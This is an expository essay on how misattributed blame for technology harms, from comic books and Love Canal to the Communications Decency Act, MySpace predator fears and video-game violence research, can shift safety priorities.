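# How misattributed blame for technology harms affects later safety priorities

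## What is misattributed blame, and why does it run ahead of the evidence?

Misattributed blame is blame placed on the wrong cause of a harm, or placed on a real cause much more heavily than the evidence supports. New technologies attract a good deal of it. Novels, radio, comic books, television, video games and smartphones have all drawn much the same complaint, and each time somebody had to decide whether to pass a law, pay for research or do nothing. These decisions affect safety because regulators, companies, funders and researchers have limited time and money. Their safety priorities, meaning the order in which they spend that time and money on different risks, can change when they blame the wrong cause.

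Comic books are a good example because the controversy is long over. In 1954, when the United States was worried about rising juvenile delinquency, the American psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published a book that named comics as a cause of children's maladjustment. The sociologist C. Wright Mills praised it in the *New York Times*, and legislators used it to restrict what comics could contain. The psychologist Amy Orben, who retells the episode in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), points out that other social changes could have explained the rise in delinquency and that adolescent aggression outlived the restrictions.

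Wertham could have been wrong in four ways, and each calls for a different correction.

- **Wrong cause.** Comics had nothing to do with delinquency. Removing every comic in the country would have changed nothing.
- **Wrong size.** Comics did push some children towards crime, but only a few, and most of the rise came from elsewhere.
- **Wrong mechanism.** Comics did harm by a route nobody was looking at. Suppose the trouble was lost sleep and not imitation of the villains. Cutting out the villains would then have been useless.
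- **Wrong actor.** The harm and the route were as described, but blame fell on the publishers when the shops that sold horror titles to eight-year-olds were better placed to prevent it.

An error of size is probably the hardest to argue with, since there is something true in it.

A mistake about blame need not do any damage to safety priorities. Distortion is the narrower thing: a change in safety priorities, caused by misattributed blame, that leaves a larger or more preventable harm with less attention. To establish it in a particular case, one has to show that:

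1. the blame outran the evidence available at the time;
2. attention or money moved because of it;
3. something more important lost out.

The words "at the time" exclude hindsight. People who acted sensibly on poor information did not misattribute blame just because a better study came along twenty years later. The word "because" excludes laws that were coming anyway, which are no evidence for the second test. The third test, which writers on this subject most often skip, requires naming what lost out and showing some sign that it did.

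Comic books probably pass the first test and seem to pass the second. On the third, Orben cites an argument that such panics let politicians turn away from harder problems such as racial justice, economic opportunity and the quality of schools. That may well be true, but it is an argument about motives, and it does not identify a school budget or youth programme that shrank because of the panic over comics. Until someone finds such an example, comics are a case of misattributed blame and only a possible case of distortion.

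### How much of a harm one exposure can explain

The standard measure for errors of size is the attributable fraction, the share of a harm that would disappear if the blamed exposure were removed. It depends on the share of people exposed (p) and the relative risk (RR), which is the rate of harm among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people.

Attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

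To derive the formula, let r be the rate of harm among people without the exposure, so the rate among people with it is r × RR. The rate across the whole population is then r(1 − p) + r × RR × p, which simplifies to r(1 + p(RR − 1)). Removing the exposure would lower this rate to r. The attributable fraction is that drop divided by the original rate, so r cancels out.

In an invented example, a country has 100,000 young people, and 90,000 of them play a certain kind of game. In a given year, 1% of those who don't play commit an offence, compared with 1.05% of players, a relative risk of 1.05. That makes 100 offenders who don't play and 945 who do, or 1,045 in all. If nobody played, there would be 1,000, so the games account for 45 of the 1,045 offenders, about 4%.

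Yet about nine in ten of the offenders (945 of 1,045) are players. A reporter who looked into each arrest would correctly find that most of the suspects play the game. But nine in ten young people in general play it too.

Another invented cause is rare but strong. Only 5% of young people have it, but it multiplies their risk by five. The fraction is about 17%, four times the figure for the games, although only about one offender in five has it. Ranking the two causes by how often they appear in offenders' histories would therefore put them in the wrong order.

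The relative risk has to reflect causation. If aggressive teenagers prefer violent games, RR will be above 1 even if the games have no effect. The fractions for several causes can also add up to more than 100%, because many harms need more than one cause at once. A cause with a small fraction can still matter. If there is a cheap way to prevent the forty-five offences, doing so may deserve priority over tackling a larger cause that nobody knows how to reduce.

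For a new technology, the share of people exposed (p) becomes visible years before the relative risk (RR) does. Americans owned about 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940, according to figures Orben quotes. Anyone could see that children were listening, but finding out how it affected them required a study with a comparison group. By the time researchers run such studies, the public has usually made up its mind.

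### Why blame gets there first

In a 1972 book about the mods and rockers, two youth subcultures of the time, the British sociologist Stanley Cohen described the usual sequence, which he called a moral panic. Some condition, event or group comes to look like a threat to society's values, and the mass media portray it in a stylised way. Editors, bishops and politicians take up positions, accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions, and society finds some way of coping. Then the panic fades, or it leaves a mark on law and policy. The sequence has no set point at which anyone measures the threat, and the experts come in only after people already take it for granted.

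Orben thinks Cohen's account explains why people become so worried but not why the same worry returns with each new device. She proposes a cycle of four stages.

The first is *panic creation*. Orben's example is Mary Preston, an American pediatrician who in 1941 reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and judged more than half of them severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Preston likened their listening to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Orben attributes much of the readiness to believe such claims to technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it. In one survey she cites, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped. If people think this way, any bad trend that coincides with a new device will seem to be caused by it.

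The next step is *political outsourcing*. Politicians gain from standing up for children, and they hand the search for an answer to scientists. During the television scare, for instance, the United States set up a media task force, which called television violence a major contributory factor in the country's violence. Orben notes that important earlier research had found no rise in aggression from television. Scientists also gain, because studying a technology in the headlines brings them funding and prestige.

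The third stage is *wheel reinvention*. Researchers have no shared theory to carry over from the last technology, so they begin with the crudest question, whether the new technology as a whole harms children in general. In time they find that content and age matter, and that unhappy children may seek out the technology as much as it makes them unhappy. When another technology appears, they return to the crude question, which Preston asked about radio and Wertham about comics.

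Orben calls the last stage *no progress; new panic*. She borrows from the technology theorist David Collingridge, who observed that by the time a technology's unwanted effects are clear, it is so embedded that controlling it is slow and expensive. In most cases the worry ends because people start worrying about a newer technology, and the question about the old one goes unanswered.

Orben's description is persuasive, but she based it on episodes that were already famous as panics, and nobody has tested it on a full list of new technologies, including those that caused little alarm. It also doesn't help distinguish false worries from true ones, because slow research that starts from scratch would fail to show whether a technology is harmful or harmless. Orben is aware of this, and she wants faster research partly to catch harmful technologies early.

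The cycle is rather vague about how a worry spreads from a handful of people to nearly everyone. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein give a more detailed account in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). They start from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Two social processes then feed it. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk reasonably adopt the belief that others appear to hold, and their agreement becomes evidence for the next person. In a reputational cascade, people go along in public to win approval or avoid censure, whatever they privately think. Each endorsement brings the risk to more people's attention, which makes it easier to recall and therefore more believable. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists,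 officials, companies or journalists who try to start this process.

The main example is Love Canal. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste in an abandoned canal in Niagara Falls, New York, then sold the site to the local Board of Education for one dollar. A school and a neighbourhood of more than 200 houses were later built there. The canal overflowed in 1976 after years of heavy rain. Tests found low levels of carcinogens in nearby basements, which the federal Environmental Protection Agency reported were not threatening. Lois Gibbs, a resident, organised her neighbours, urged them to report every suspected symptom, and at one point took coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news. In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and within days President Carter did too. The governor, who was in a close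 race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families.

In 1980 somebody leaked a study that had found abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents, and it reached the front page of the *New York Times*. The EPA's reviewers had not seen the study before the leak. Scientists later rejected it as flawed, but anyone who questioned such findings at the time risked being called an accessory to a cover-up. Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste that year, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years. By 1994 the total had reached $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein regard the affair as a costly mistake, citing follow-up studies that found no abnormal health trends among the residents.

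The three tests give a less clear result here. On the first, the alarm from 1978 to 1980 clearly went beyond the evidence available at the time. On the second, the EPA had begun drafting a law on waste dumps before the publicity, though Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage. On the third, they report that the American public in 1987 ranked hazardous waste sites above indoor air pollution and every other environmental problem on the EPA's list. That ranking gives some idea of which problems might have lost out, but it doesn't show that any did.

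The verdict of "no harm" has not held up entirely either. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2008), in *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents*, followed 6,181 former residents and found that their overall death rate from 1979 to 1996 was no different from that of the state or the county. But more of them than expected died from heart attacks and from external causes such as suicide and road accidents. Clapp (2009), an environmental health researcher, found these results the most striking in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*. He also stressed that nobody could measure what residents had breathed or touched before 1978, which could hide real effects, and that most of them were still fairly young when the study ended. On cancer, Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009), in *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*, counted 304 diagnoses, with some types above the comparison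 rate. None of this vindicates the panic of 1980. The extra suicides could have come from the upheaval as easily as from the chemicals, in which case blaming the chemicals would get the mechanism wrong. Still, Love Canal is the best-known example of a false scare, and it is no longer obvious that the scare was false.

A cascade explains how a belief about technology spreads, but not why such beliefs very often take the form of accusations. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (2022, first published in 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone sorted explanations of social problems into four kinds. In an accidental story, the cause is fate or nature. In a mechanical story, something without a will of its own acts as somebody designed it to. In an inadvertent story, people act on purpose but cause harm they did not foresee. In an intentional story, they know what harm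 they will cause, and the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives the example of companies that choose profits over controlling pollution. Only the accidental story leaves nobody to blame and little to regulate. Anyone who wants to move a problem out of that category can blame a new technology. For example, delinquency with many tangled causes is close to bad luck, but if comics cause it, their publishers can be held responsible.

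Blame does not always determine policy. *Measles, Media and Memory* applies Stone's scheme to newspaper coverage of measles and finds that, over the decades, the coverage first treated the disease as an accident of nature, then blamed ignorance and careless budget cuts, and later blamed people who deliberately spread misinformation. Stone associates that last kind of story with conservatives, but vaccination policy moved in the liberal direction over the same period, with more federal involvement. Evidence that blame shifted therefore does not show that funding or law shifted with it.

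People who blame a technology for harm seldom cite its effect on themselves. Davison (1983), in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, proposed that most people think a persuasive message in the mass media affects others more than it affects them, and that they sometimes act on that expectation even when the message has little real effect. Monck's *The Third Person Effect* quotes a passage from the paper about two American surveys from 1945. Nearly four in five respondents said that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitude towards Jews in the United States, but in one of the surveys, over half expected other people's attitudes to change. Davison's other evidence came from a handful of small experiments, and he recognised that people may instead be right about others and underestimate the effect on themselves. The extensive later research, including the review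 *The Third-Person Effect 40 Years After Davison Penned It*, separates this gap in perception from its consequences for behaviour. The gap also seems to depend on the content. According to the research summarised in *When it affects me*, people presume that undesirable messages, such as media violence, influence others more strongly than desirable ones do. People can therefore blame media for harm even when nobody reports having been changed by it.

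Unfamiliarity plays a part too. In *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, Protzko and Schooler (2023) gave 1,500 American adults a list of 24 technologies and social changes. Participants ticked the ones they had experienced while growing up and, separately, the ones they believed were corrupting the young. They ticked newer items as corrupting more often, with 73% choosing social media, 59% the internet, 31% television, 5% radio and 2% novels.

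Comparing each person's own answers with one another removes the effect of general gloom about the young. On average, people were 56% more likely to call something corrupting if they had not grown up with it. That figure probably overstates the effect of experience alone, because the coefficient behind it fell from −0.09 to −0.04 once the model allowed for some items being more alarming to everyone than others. It stayed at −0.04 after an adjustment for age. The questionnaire was also leading, since it told participants that children appear to be in decline and then asked why. Protzko and Schooler make no claim about whether any of the items is harmful. People who grew up with something may have learned that it is safe, or may just have got used to it.

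In *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, the philosopher Tomislav Bracanović (2026) doubts that experts do better in the case of AI. He starts from an evolutionary argument. Mistaking a shadow for an intruder does little harm, while missing a real intruder can be fatal, so natural selection favoured minds that see too many intruders. He thinks AI ethicists inherit the same bias, and that their profession rewards them for finding new moral problems. He grants that many of their concerns are legitimate and that no study has tested how prone ethicists are to this error, so his claim remains a hypothesis.

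The argument that a miss is worse than a false alarm can also be used to defend alarm. If a miss really is much worse, then raising the alarm early is the right policy, even when most alarms turn out to be false. Wertham made this case himself, writing that a good gardener sprays the whole field and doesn't wait to find the fault in each plant. Orben answers that this kind of precaution tends to count a technology's harms and leave out its benefits.

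### The trouble with the word "panic"

Critics of this literature object that calling a worry a "panic" prejudges the question, because it suggests that the people who worry are not thinking clearly and that nobody needs to look at the evidence. The word is also convenient for the companies people are worried about.

Adam Thierer, a policy researcher at the Mercatus Center of George Mason University, has done much to promote the term "technopanic". *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle* (Thierer, 2013) defines it neutrally, as an intense public, political and academic response to a new medium or technology, but then treats exaggeration as the crucial element of every technopanic. It recommends education and coping over regulation, partly on the ground that panics divert attention from worse risks. Thierer had earlier written on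 the theme for the magazine of the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that brings together state legislators and corporations. In *Availability Cascades*, the technology investor Marc Andreessen calls Kuran and Sunstein's idea the most important he has met in 20 years, beneath a quotation from H. L. Mencken about politicians who frighten the public with imaginary hobgoblins.

Scholars with no product to defend have raised a different objection. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argued against Sunstein that disputes about risk are partly disputes about how people want to live. If so, handing those disputes to experts in cost-benefit analysis hides the disagreement without resolving it. For example, someone may oppose giving every child a phone whatever the studies find about depression, and it would be wrong to count that view as a mistake about causes.

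A concept is not false just because industry likes it, and the better versions of these ideas do not assume that the public is mistaken. Kuran and Sunstein include the struggle for black civil rights among their examples of cascades, and they say that such campaigns often do good by forcing neglected problems into the open. In their sense, a cascade is a way for beliefs to spread, whether those beliefs are true or false. "Panic" is harder to defend as a neutral term, because in ordinary speech it implies that people are overreacting.

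It works better to describe public worry about a technology separately from judging whether it was justified. A technology panic is a period of intense public worry about a new technology, justified or not. A false alarm is a warning that people acted on or widely believed and that later evidence does not support. A missed warning is an early warning that people dismissed and that later proved right. There have been enough missed warnings to make that label as necessary as "false alarm". Anyone who uses either label should cite the later evidence. Nearly half a century on, Love Canal still doesn't clearly fit either one.

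## What did the early internet scares change in law?

Scares about teenage hackers, internet pornography, and adults using social networks to find children reached the United States Congress between 1983 and 2006. Popular accounts credit a film or a magazine cover with the laws that followed, so the order of events matters for judging those claims.

### Teenage hackers and *WarGames*

*WarGames* opened in June 1983. In the film, a teenager connects by telephone to what he thinks is a computer game, but he has broken into a military computer, and he nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David that weekend. On 8 June, according to MEL Magazine, he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked whether such a thing could really happen. A week later he was told that the problem was much worse than he thought, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like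 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. Both accounts rely on Fred Kaplan's history of cyber war.

A 1983 congressional hearing on computer security began with a clip from the film in which Broderick's character breaks into his school's computer, according to a Slate article quoted in Now I Know's *How Matthew Broderick Helped Shape American Computer Law*. The nostalgia site Throwbacks quotes members of Congress calling the film "a realistic representation" of what a home computer could dial into.

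By the time of the hearings, Congress had a real case to consider as well as the film *WarGames*. The 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee named after the local area code, had broken into several large computers, including one at the Los Alamos National Laboratory. BRG's *Nervous System* describes the hearing of 26 September 1983, where Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the group and a fan of the film, testified. The laboratory's head of operational security also testified and had to explain how the break-in had happened.

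Congress passed a narrow computer crime law in October 1984 and extended it in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The 1983 film *WarGames* probably sped up the federal law, and it influenced how legislators imagined computer criminals. Congress would very likely have passed a law without the film, since Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a similar bill in 1977 and Florida had passed a state law in 1978.

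The blame was only slightly exaggerated. No teenager was about to start a nuclear war, but outsiders could get into sensitive machines, as Reagan's own advisers admitted. If there was an error, it was about who could best prevent the harm. The 414s got in largely by trying default passwords that the owners had never changed, and a law against intruders gave the owners no reason to change them. But New America credits Reagan's question with a major overhaul of computer security at the Defense Department, so the government was also working to secure its own computers. Nothing obviously more important was neglected in 1984.

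Congress later kept widening the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act until it covered nearly any computer on the internet. Security researchers complained that this exposed them to prosecution for looking for flaws, and discouraging that work harms safety. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. But most of the widening came in the 1990s and is hard to blame on the 1983 film *WarGames*.

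### Pornography and the Communications Decency Act

The dates do not support the usual account of the best-known internet scare, which blames an undergraduate study that *Time* put on its cover in the summer of 1995 for frightening Congress into censoring the internet.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 February 1995 | Senator James Exon introduces the Communications Decency Act |
| 23 March 1995 | A Senate committee approves it |
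| 14 June 1995 | The full Senate adopts it, 84 votes to 16 |
| 26 June 1995 | *Time*'s issue on "cyberporn", dated 3 July, is on sale |
| 30 June 1995 | Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden introduce a rival bill |
| 4 August 1995 | The House adopts the rival bill, 420 votes to 4 |
| 1 February 1996 | Congress passes a telecommunications law that contains both |
| 26 June 1997 | The Supreme Court strikes down the rules on indecency |

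Most of these dates come from a timeline kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that fought the bill. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported the committee vote, and TidBITS's *"Decency" Act Passes Senate* (1995) gives the date of the Senate vote. The Senate voted twelve days before the magazine appeared.

According to *Time*'s *Online Erotica*, people had written the bill off a few weeks before the vote, and the chairman of the Commerce Committee planned to block it. Then Exon asked a friend to download some of the worst pictures he could find, put printouts in a blue folder and invited senators to come to his desk and look. C-SPAN carried the debate live, and few senators wanted to cast a vote that an opponent could call pro-pornography. The evidence behind the 84 votes was a folder of pictures chosen for being shocking. The pictures could show that such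 material existed, but not how common it was or how often children came across it.

People involved have since confused the order of events. Cox (2020), the co-author of the rival bill, places the Senate debate in the summer of 1996. Philip Elmer-DeWitt, who wrote the cover story, now says that Exon had looked inside a folder of the study's findings, although his own 1995 article gives the version with the friend. The study did have some influence before it came out. Mike Godwin, EFF's lawyer, wrote that Carnegie Mellon University cut off its sex newsgroups after hearing from the student. EFF also published his claim that an aide to Senator Charles Grassley knew of the work the previous November. Godwin strongly opposed the study, and neither claim connects it to Exon's bill.

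#### What was wrong with the study

The student was Marty Rimm, and the *Georgetown Law Journal* published his paper. 21stC's *Cyberporn study* points out that the journal did not use peer review and that Rimm's deal with the journal and *Time* kept anyone else from reading the paper before publication.

Rimm's team gathered 917,410 listings of pictures, stories and film clips from "adult" bulletin boards, which were private computers that customers dialled into and paid to use. Separately, it counted the pictures in certain image-posting groups on Usenet, a worldwide set of message boards carried partly over the internet, and found that 83.5% of them were pornographic.

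On the day the magazine appeared, Grassley told the Senate that 83.5% of 900,000 images were pornographic and that all of them were on the internet, according to the Congressional Record's *Cyberporn* (1995). He had combined two unrelated figures. The 900,000 items were on bulletin boards, where about half of the operators asked for proof of age, and the 83.5% applied only to a small part of Usenet. R Street's *The 'cyberporn' scare of 1995, and the early Web's corrective power* reports that Godwin compared the method to surveying the adult bookshops of Times Square and applying the results to Barnes & Noble.

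Estimates of how much of the internet was pornographic depended on the method used. Pornographic image files made up about 3% of Usenet messages, and Usenet carried 11.5% of internet traffic, which together imply a share of about a third of one percent. Ten days after the magazine appeared, *Talking Back to Time* (Rosenberg, 1995) put the share at less than half of one percent. Rimm argued for 2.5%, because pictures are much larger files than text. Rosenberg found that argument persuasive, but 2.5% is still only about a thirtieth of the figure Grassley gave. Rimm's team also looked at 11,576 sites on the World Wide Web, the easiest part of the internet for a child to use, and found sexual images on nine.

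So the blame went further than the evidence available at the time supported. Rosenberg describes scholars and reporters criticizing the study in detail within days on the Well, an online discussion forum. The magazine's article printed the 3% and 11.5% figures, though not their product. It also reported that there was no evidence that child molesters online were a greater danger than the many other threats children face, and that the head of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children knew of 10 or 12 prominent cases in the past year. These passages received much less emphasis than the cover picture of a horrified child at a keyboard.

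Elmer-DeWitt at first called the criticism "picky". A few days later he told the Associated Press that he should have reported the doubts about the study (*Internet Porn Survey Debated*, 1995). He had also cut a sentence that distinguished bulletin boards from the internet, because it was clunky and he needed to lose 50 lines. In *Finding Marty Rimm* (2015), he calls the story by far the worst of his career.

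The public seems to have reacted more calmly than the Senate. A poll of 1,000 Americans for *Time* and CNN found 42% in favour of broadcasting-style controls on sexual content online and 48% against. Grassley dropped Rimm from the witness list for his hearing. The House, voting less than six weeks after the *Time* cover appeared, took the opposite approach to the Senate's.

#### What survived

Cox and Wyden had a different problem in mind as well. A New York court had just held Prodigy, an online service, liable for a defamatory post by an anonymous user. An earlier ruling had let its competitor CompuServe off in a similar case. The court distinguished them on the ground that Prodigy had rules about what users could post and CompuServe did not. A company could thus avoid liability by making no attempt to keep order, which Cox considered a perverse incentive. (The Prodigy post accused an investment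 firm's founder, Jordan Belfort, of fraud. He was later convicted of it.)

Chris Cox and Ron Wyden's House bill protected online services from liability for most of what users posted and for removing material in good faith. Negotiators from the two chambers kept both this bill and Senator Exon's text. Above the Law's *Author Of Section 230 Chris Cox Says All The Critics Are Wrong* (2020) explains that 84 senators were already on record supporting Exon's text, and the Senate's negotiators did not want them to look as if they had changed sides on pornography. Most of the House bill became Section 230 of the Communications Act. The conference report, reproduced in *47 USC 230's Legislative History* on Eric Goldman's blog, gives overruling the Prodigy decision as one of the section's purposes.

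In *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union*, the Supreme Court (1997) struck down the parts of the Act that made it a crime to send or display "indecent" or "patently offensive" material to anyone under 18. The Act did not define "indecent," and it would have suppressed much that adults had a right to read. The Court also noted that Congress had made no detailed findings on the Act's special problems, or even held hearings on them. It left in place the ban on sending obscene material to minors, and nobody had challenged Section 230.

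Congress then tried narrower laws. The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 targeted commercial websites, but the courts never let it take effect. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, also passed in 1998, requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from children under 13. The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires schools and libraries that take certain federal subsidies to filter out obscene images, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2003.

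The Court accepted a finding that the odds of a user reaching a sexually explicit site by accident were "slim", but later surveys cast some doubt on it. In telephone surveys by the Crimes against Children Research Center at the University of New Hampshire, about a quarter of internet users aged 10 to 17 reported unwanted exposure to sexual pictures in the year before the 1999–2000 survey, and about a third did so in 2005. These results don't support the 83.5% figure, and exposure is not the same as harm. They do suggest that parents who worried in 1995 about their children stumbling on pornography were closer than the judges to describing what children would encounter by 2005.

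There is no sign that the 1995 scare slowed the prosecution of child pornography online. The Justice Department had not asked for a new law and was already pursuing these cases, with some 40 arrests in 14 states in a single operation in 1993. But if Section 230's protection made companies careless about harassment and abuse on their services, the scare helped to produce a far larger safety problem than the one it was about. Cox's answer is that without the law, companies would have stopped moderating altogether. Both claims depend on what the internet would have been like without Section 230, which nobody can observe. The Prodigy ruling would also have called for some response from Congress even if Exon had never made his folder.

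### Predators on MySpace

By 2006 MySpace was the largest social network in the United States, and many of its members were teenagers. The television programme *To Catch a Predator* was filming men who had gone to meet decoys posing as children. That May, Representative Michael Fitzpatrick introduced the Deleting Online Predators Act, which would have required schools and libraries receiving federal internet subsidies to block minors' access to social networks and chat rooms. The House passed it in July by 410 votes to 15, but the Senate never voted on it.

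Fitzpatrick's bill fits the description of a technopanic that the media scholar Alice Marwick gave in a 2008 essay on MySpace, which Thierer quotes. Marwick thought such panics treat young people's use of a new medium as a sickness and end in attempts to control either the young people or the companies. The bill would have kept teenagers off MySpace in the library but not at home, and it placed no new restriction on adult offenders.

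Politicians and journalists often repeated that one child in five had received a sexual solicitation online. The figure accurately reflected the New Hampshire centre's first survey, but that survey counted any unwanted sexual talk or request as a solicitation. Nearly half of the solicitations came from other people under 18, and only 3% of those surveyed had received an aggressive one, in which someone tried to make contact by telephone, by post or in person.

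Janis Wolak and colleagues at the same centre also studied a national sample of crimes in which an adult had met a minor online and the police had made an arrest. Most of the victims were girls aged 13 to 15. Most offenders did not hide that they were adults who wanted sex, and most victims met them and had sex with them more than once. Half of the victims felt love or a close bond for the offender, and violence occurred in 5% of cases. These were serious crimes, but they were much more like statutory rape than abduction by a stranger in disguise. People had therefore feared the wrong mechanism, and telling children never to give out their address does little to protect a 14-year-old who believes she is in a relationship.

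In January 2008 MySpace and the attorneys general of 49 states agreed to set up the Internet Safety Technical Task Force, and a Harvard research centre ran it. The attorneys general had been pressing for age verification. The task force's report, published a year later, concluded that bullying and harassment, mostly by other young people, were the most frequent threats to minors, and it did not endorse any single technology as a solution. Several attorneys general rejected these conclusions, objecting that the report played down predators and relied on old research.

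The complaint about old research was reasonable, because Wolak's sample consisted of arrests made in 2000 and 2001, before MySpace existed. When the New Hampshire researchers repeated the work for 2006, they found that arrests for soliciting real minors online had risen by 21% in six years, while the proportion of teenagers using the internet had also grown considerably. Such cases, including those involving police decoys, made up about 1% of all arrests for sex crimes against children and teenagers, so the attorneys general were right that predators used the internet but overstated its share of the problem.

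In a later scare, the strangers may not have existed. From about 2015, newspapers reported on online "suicide games" such as Blue Whale and Momo, in which an unseen organiser supposedly led children through a series of challenges ending in suicide. *Online Suicide Games* (Bada and Clayton, 2020) found no evidence that the games were real. Two British police forces had issued warnings while saying they knew of no cases in their areas, and schools had written to parents. In India, a court ordered websites to shut down. One helpline was taking 35 calls a day. Bada and Clayton believe that the warnings made children curious about the games. That is plausible, but their evidence was only five interviews and a review of news reports.

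### Strangers, relatives and classmates

If fear of online strangers displaced other safety priorities, the children most likely to have suffered were those abused by someone they knew and those bullied by classmates. Strangers made up only about 7% of offenders in sexual assaults on minors that police recorded in the 1990s, according to figures the US Bureau of Justice Statistics published in 2000. The rest were relatives and acquaintances.

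Police shifted their effort toward online stings. Between 2000 and 2006, arrests of people who had solicited an undercover officer posing as a minor rose by 381%, while arrests of those who had solicited a real minor rose by 21%. Stings are useful because some of the men they catch would have gone on to approach a child, but they take up time that officers could spend investigating abuse within families.

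No one seems to have compared what police forces and child protection agencies spent on online strangers with what they spent on abuse by people the child knew, or tested whether more spending on one meant less on the other. Cases of child sexual abuse confirmed by the American authorities fell by more than half between 1992 and 2010. That figure shows no sign that neglect of abuse at home was making it worse, but it depends on what agencies looked for, and the fall might have been steeper with more money.

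There is even less evidence about harassment. States did pass laws against cyberbullying in these years, but nobody has measured whether they would have acted sooner without the predator scare. One case suggests that the law was poorly prepared. In 2006 Megan Meier, a 13-year-old in Missouri, killed herself after receiving cruel messages from a boy she thought she had met on MySpace. His account was a hoax involving the mother of a former friend, who lived on the same street. Missouri prosecutors found no state law that covered what the woman had done, so federal prosecutors in Los Angeles charged her under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, arguing that breaking MySpace's terms of service was a form of hacking. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours in 2008, and the judge threw out the verdict the following year.

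## Did blaming video games for shootings redirect research on violence?

In *Fox News panelist sparks debate* (Mesa, 2026), the game design professor Carly Kocurek dates the moral alarm over video games to 1976, when the arcade game *Death Race* let players run over stick figures with a car. For the next twenty years, people mostly worried that games would harm children's moral character. Then they began to blame games for mass shootings, and anyone who believes this has a reason to study games instead of guns.

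### From *Mortal Kombat* to the Supreme Court

*Mortal Kombat*, a bloody fighting game with digitised actors, reached home consoles in September 1993, a year of record gun homicides in the United States. A former aide to Senator Joe Lieberman, whose son wanted a copy, was appalled by the game and took it to the senator. Lieberman and Senator Herb Kohl held hearings that December and the following March. They also attacked *Night Trap*, in which the player tries to save young women from vampires, but which critics described as a game about killing the women.

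Lieberman wanted age ratings and threatened to legislate for them. The industry set up its own ratings board in 1994, and that board still decides which games are labeled for players 17 and over. The two hearings were rather confused, but the result took little effort and was probably useful.

In April 1999 two students who had played the shooting game *Doom* murdered twelve schoolmates and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado. GamesIndustry.biz's *APA reaffirms stance on video games and violent behaviour* traces the idea that violent games contribute to mass shootings to that massacre. After *Grand Theft Auto III* came out in 2001, lawsuits accused its makers of inspiring real murders, according to Kovac's *GTA has always raised anxieties over video games and violence*.

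Several states and cities tried to stop shops from selling violent games to minors, but courts repeatedly blocked their laws. California's 2005 law set a fine of up to $1,000 for selling or renting such games to anyone under 18. It covered games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault the image of a human being, if the game also met an offensiveness test borrowed from obscenity law.

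In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the First Amendment protects games as it protects books and films, and that the country has no tradition of keeping depictions of violence from children. California therefore had to show that it had a compelling reason for the law and that the law closely fit that reason. The state relied mainly on studies by the psychologist Craig Anderson. The Court held that these did not prove that games make minors act aggressively, and that any effects were "both small and indistinguishable from effects produced by other media". Anderson had conceded that researchers found the same effects in children who watched Bugs Bunny cartoons, which California did not restrict.

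Two of the seven, Justice Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed only that the law was too vague, and Alito thought his colleagues had assumed too quickly that games affect children no differently from books. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented and found the evidence good enough. The judgment is also a poorer guide to the science than people often suppose, because a state needs much stronger proof to regulate stories than to regulate lead paint. California could therefore lose even if Anderson was right.

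### What the studies measured

Anderson and another psychologist, Brad Bushman, developed the general aggression model, the theory behind most of the research that finds harm. According to this theory, playing a violent game prompts aggressive thoughts and feelings. These affect how the player interprets what other people do, so an accidental shove looks deliberate and the player is more likely to shove back. With enough repetition, this way of interpreting other people becomes a habit. In an extended version of the theory, the person who gets shoved also becomes more aggressive, and the effect spreads.

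Experiments test for short-term effects. Volunteers play a violent or a non-violent game, and then the researcher gives them a chance to do something unpleasant to someone. APA Division 46's *The News Media, Public Education and Public Policy Committee*, a statement from the media psychologists' division of the American Psychological Association (APA), lists the usual measures, which include giving someone hot sauce, ice water or bursts of white noise. In the most common version, participants believe they are racing an opponent to press a button, though there is normally no opponent, and they choose how loud or long a blast of noise the loser will hear.

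Researchers can score this noise-blast task by the volume of the noise, its length, the first blast only, or some combination. In *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (2019), Przybylski and Weinstein report that more than 125 papers have used the task and that researchers have scored it in more than 155 ways. This flexibility is a serious weakness because a researcher who picks a score after seeing the data has many chances to find an effect that isn't there.

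Another difficulty with the experiments is that the violent game may also be harder or more competitive than the game the other group plays, and losing makes people cross. The Institute of Medicine's *Priorities for Research to Reduce the Threat of Firearm-Related Violence* (2013) raises this objection, though its committee found the experiments "very convincing" on short-term effects. A handful of researchers have since run experiments with the analysis fixed in advance, and Przybylski and Weinstein report that these detected no effect of brief play on aggression.

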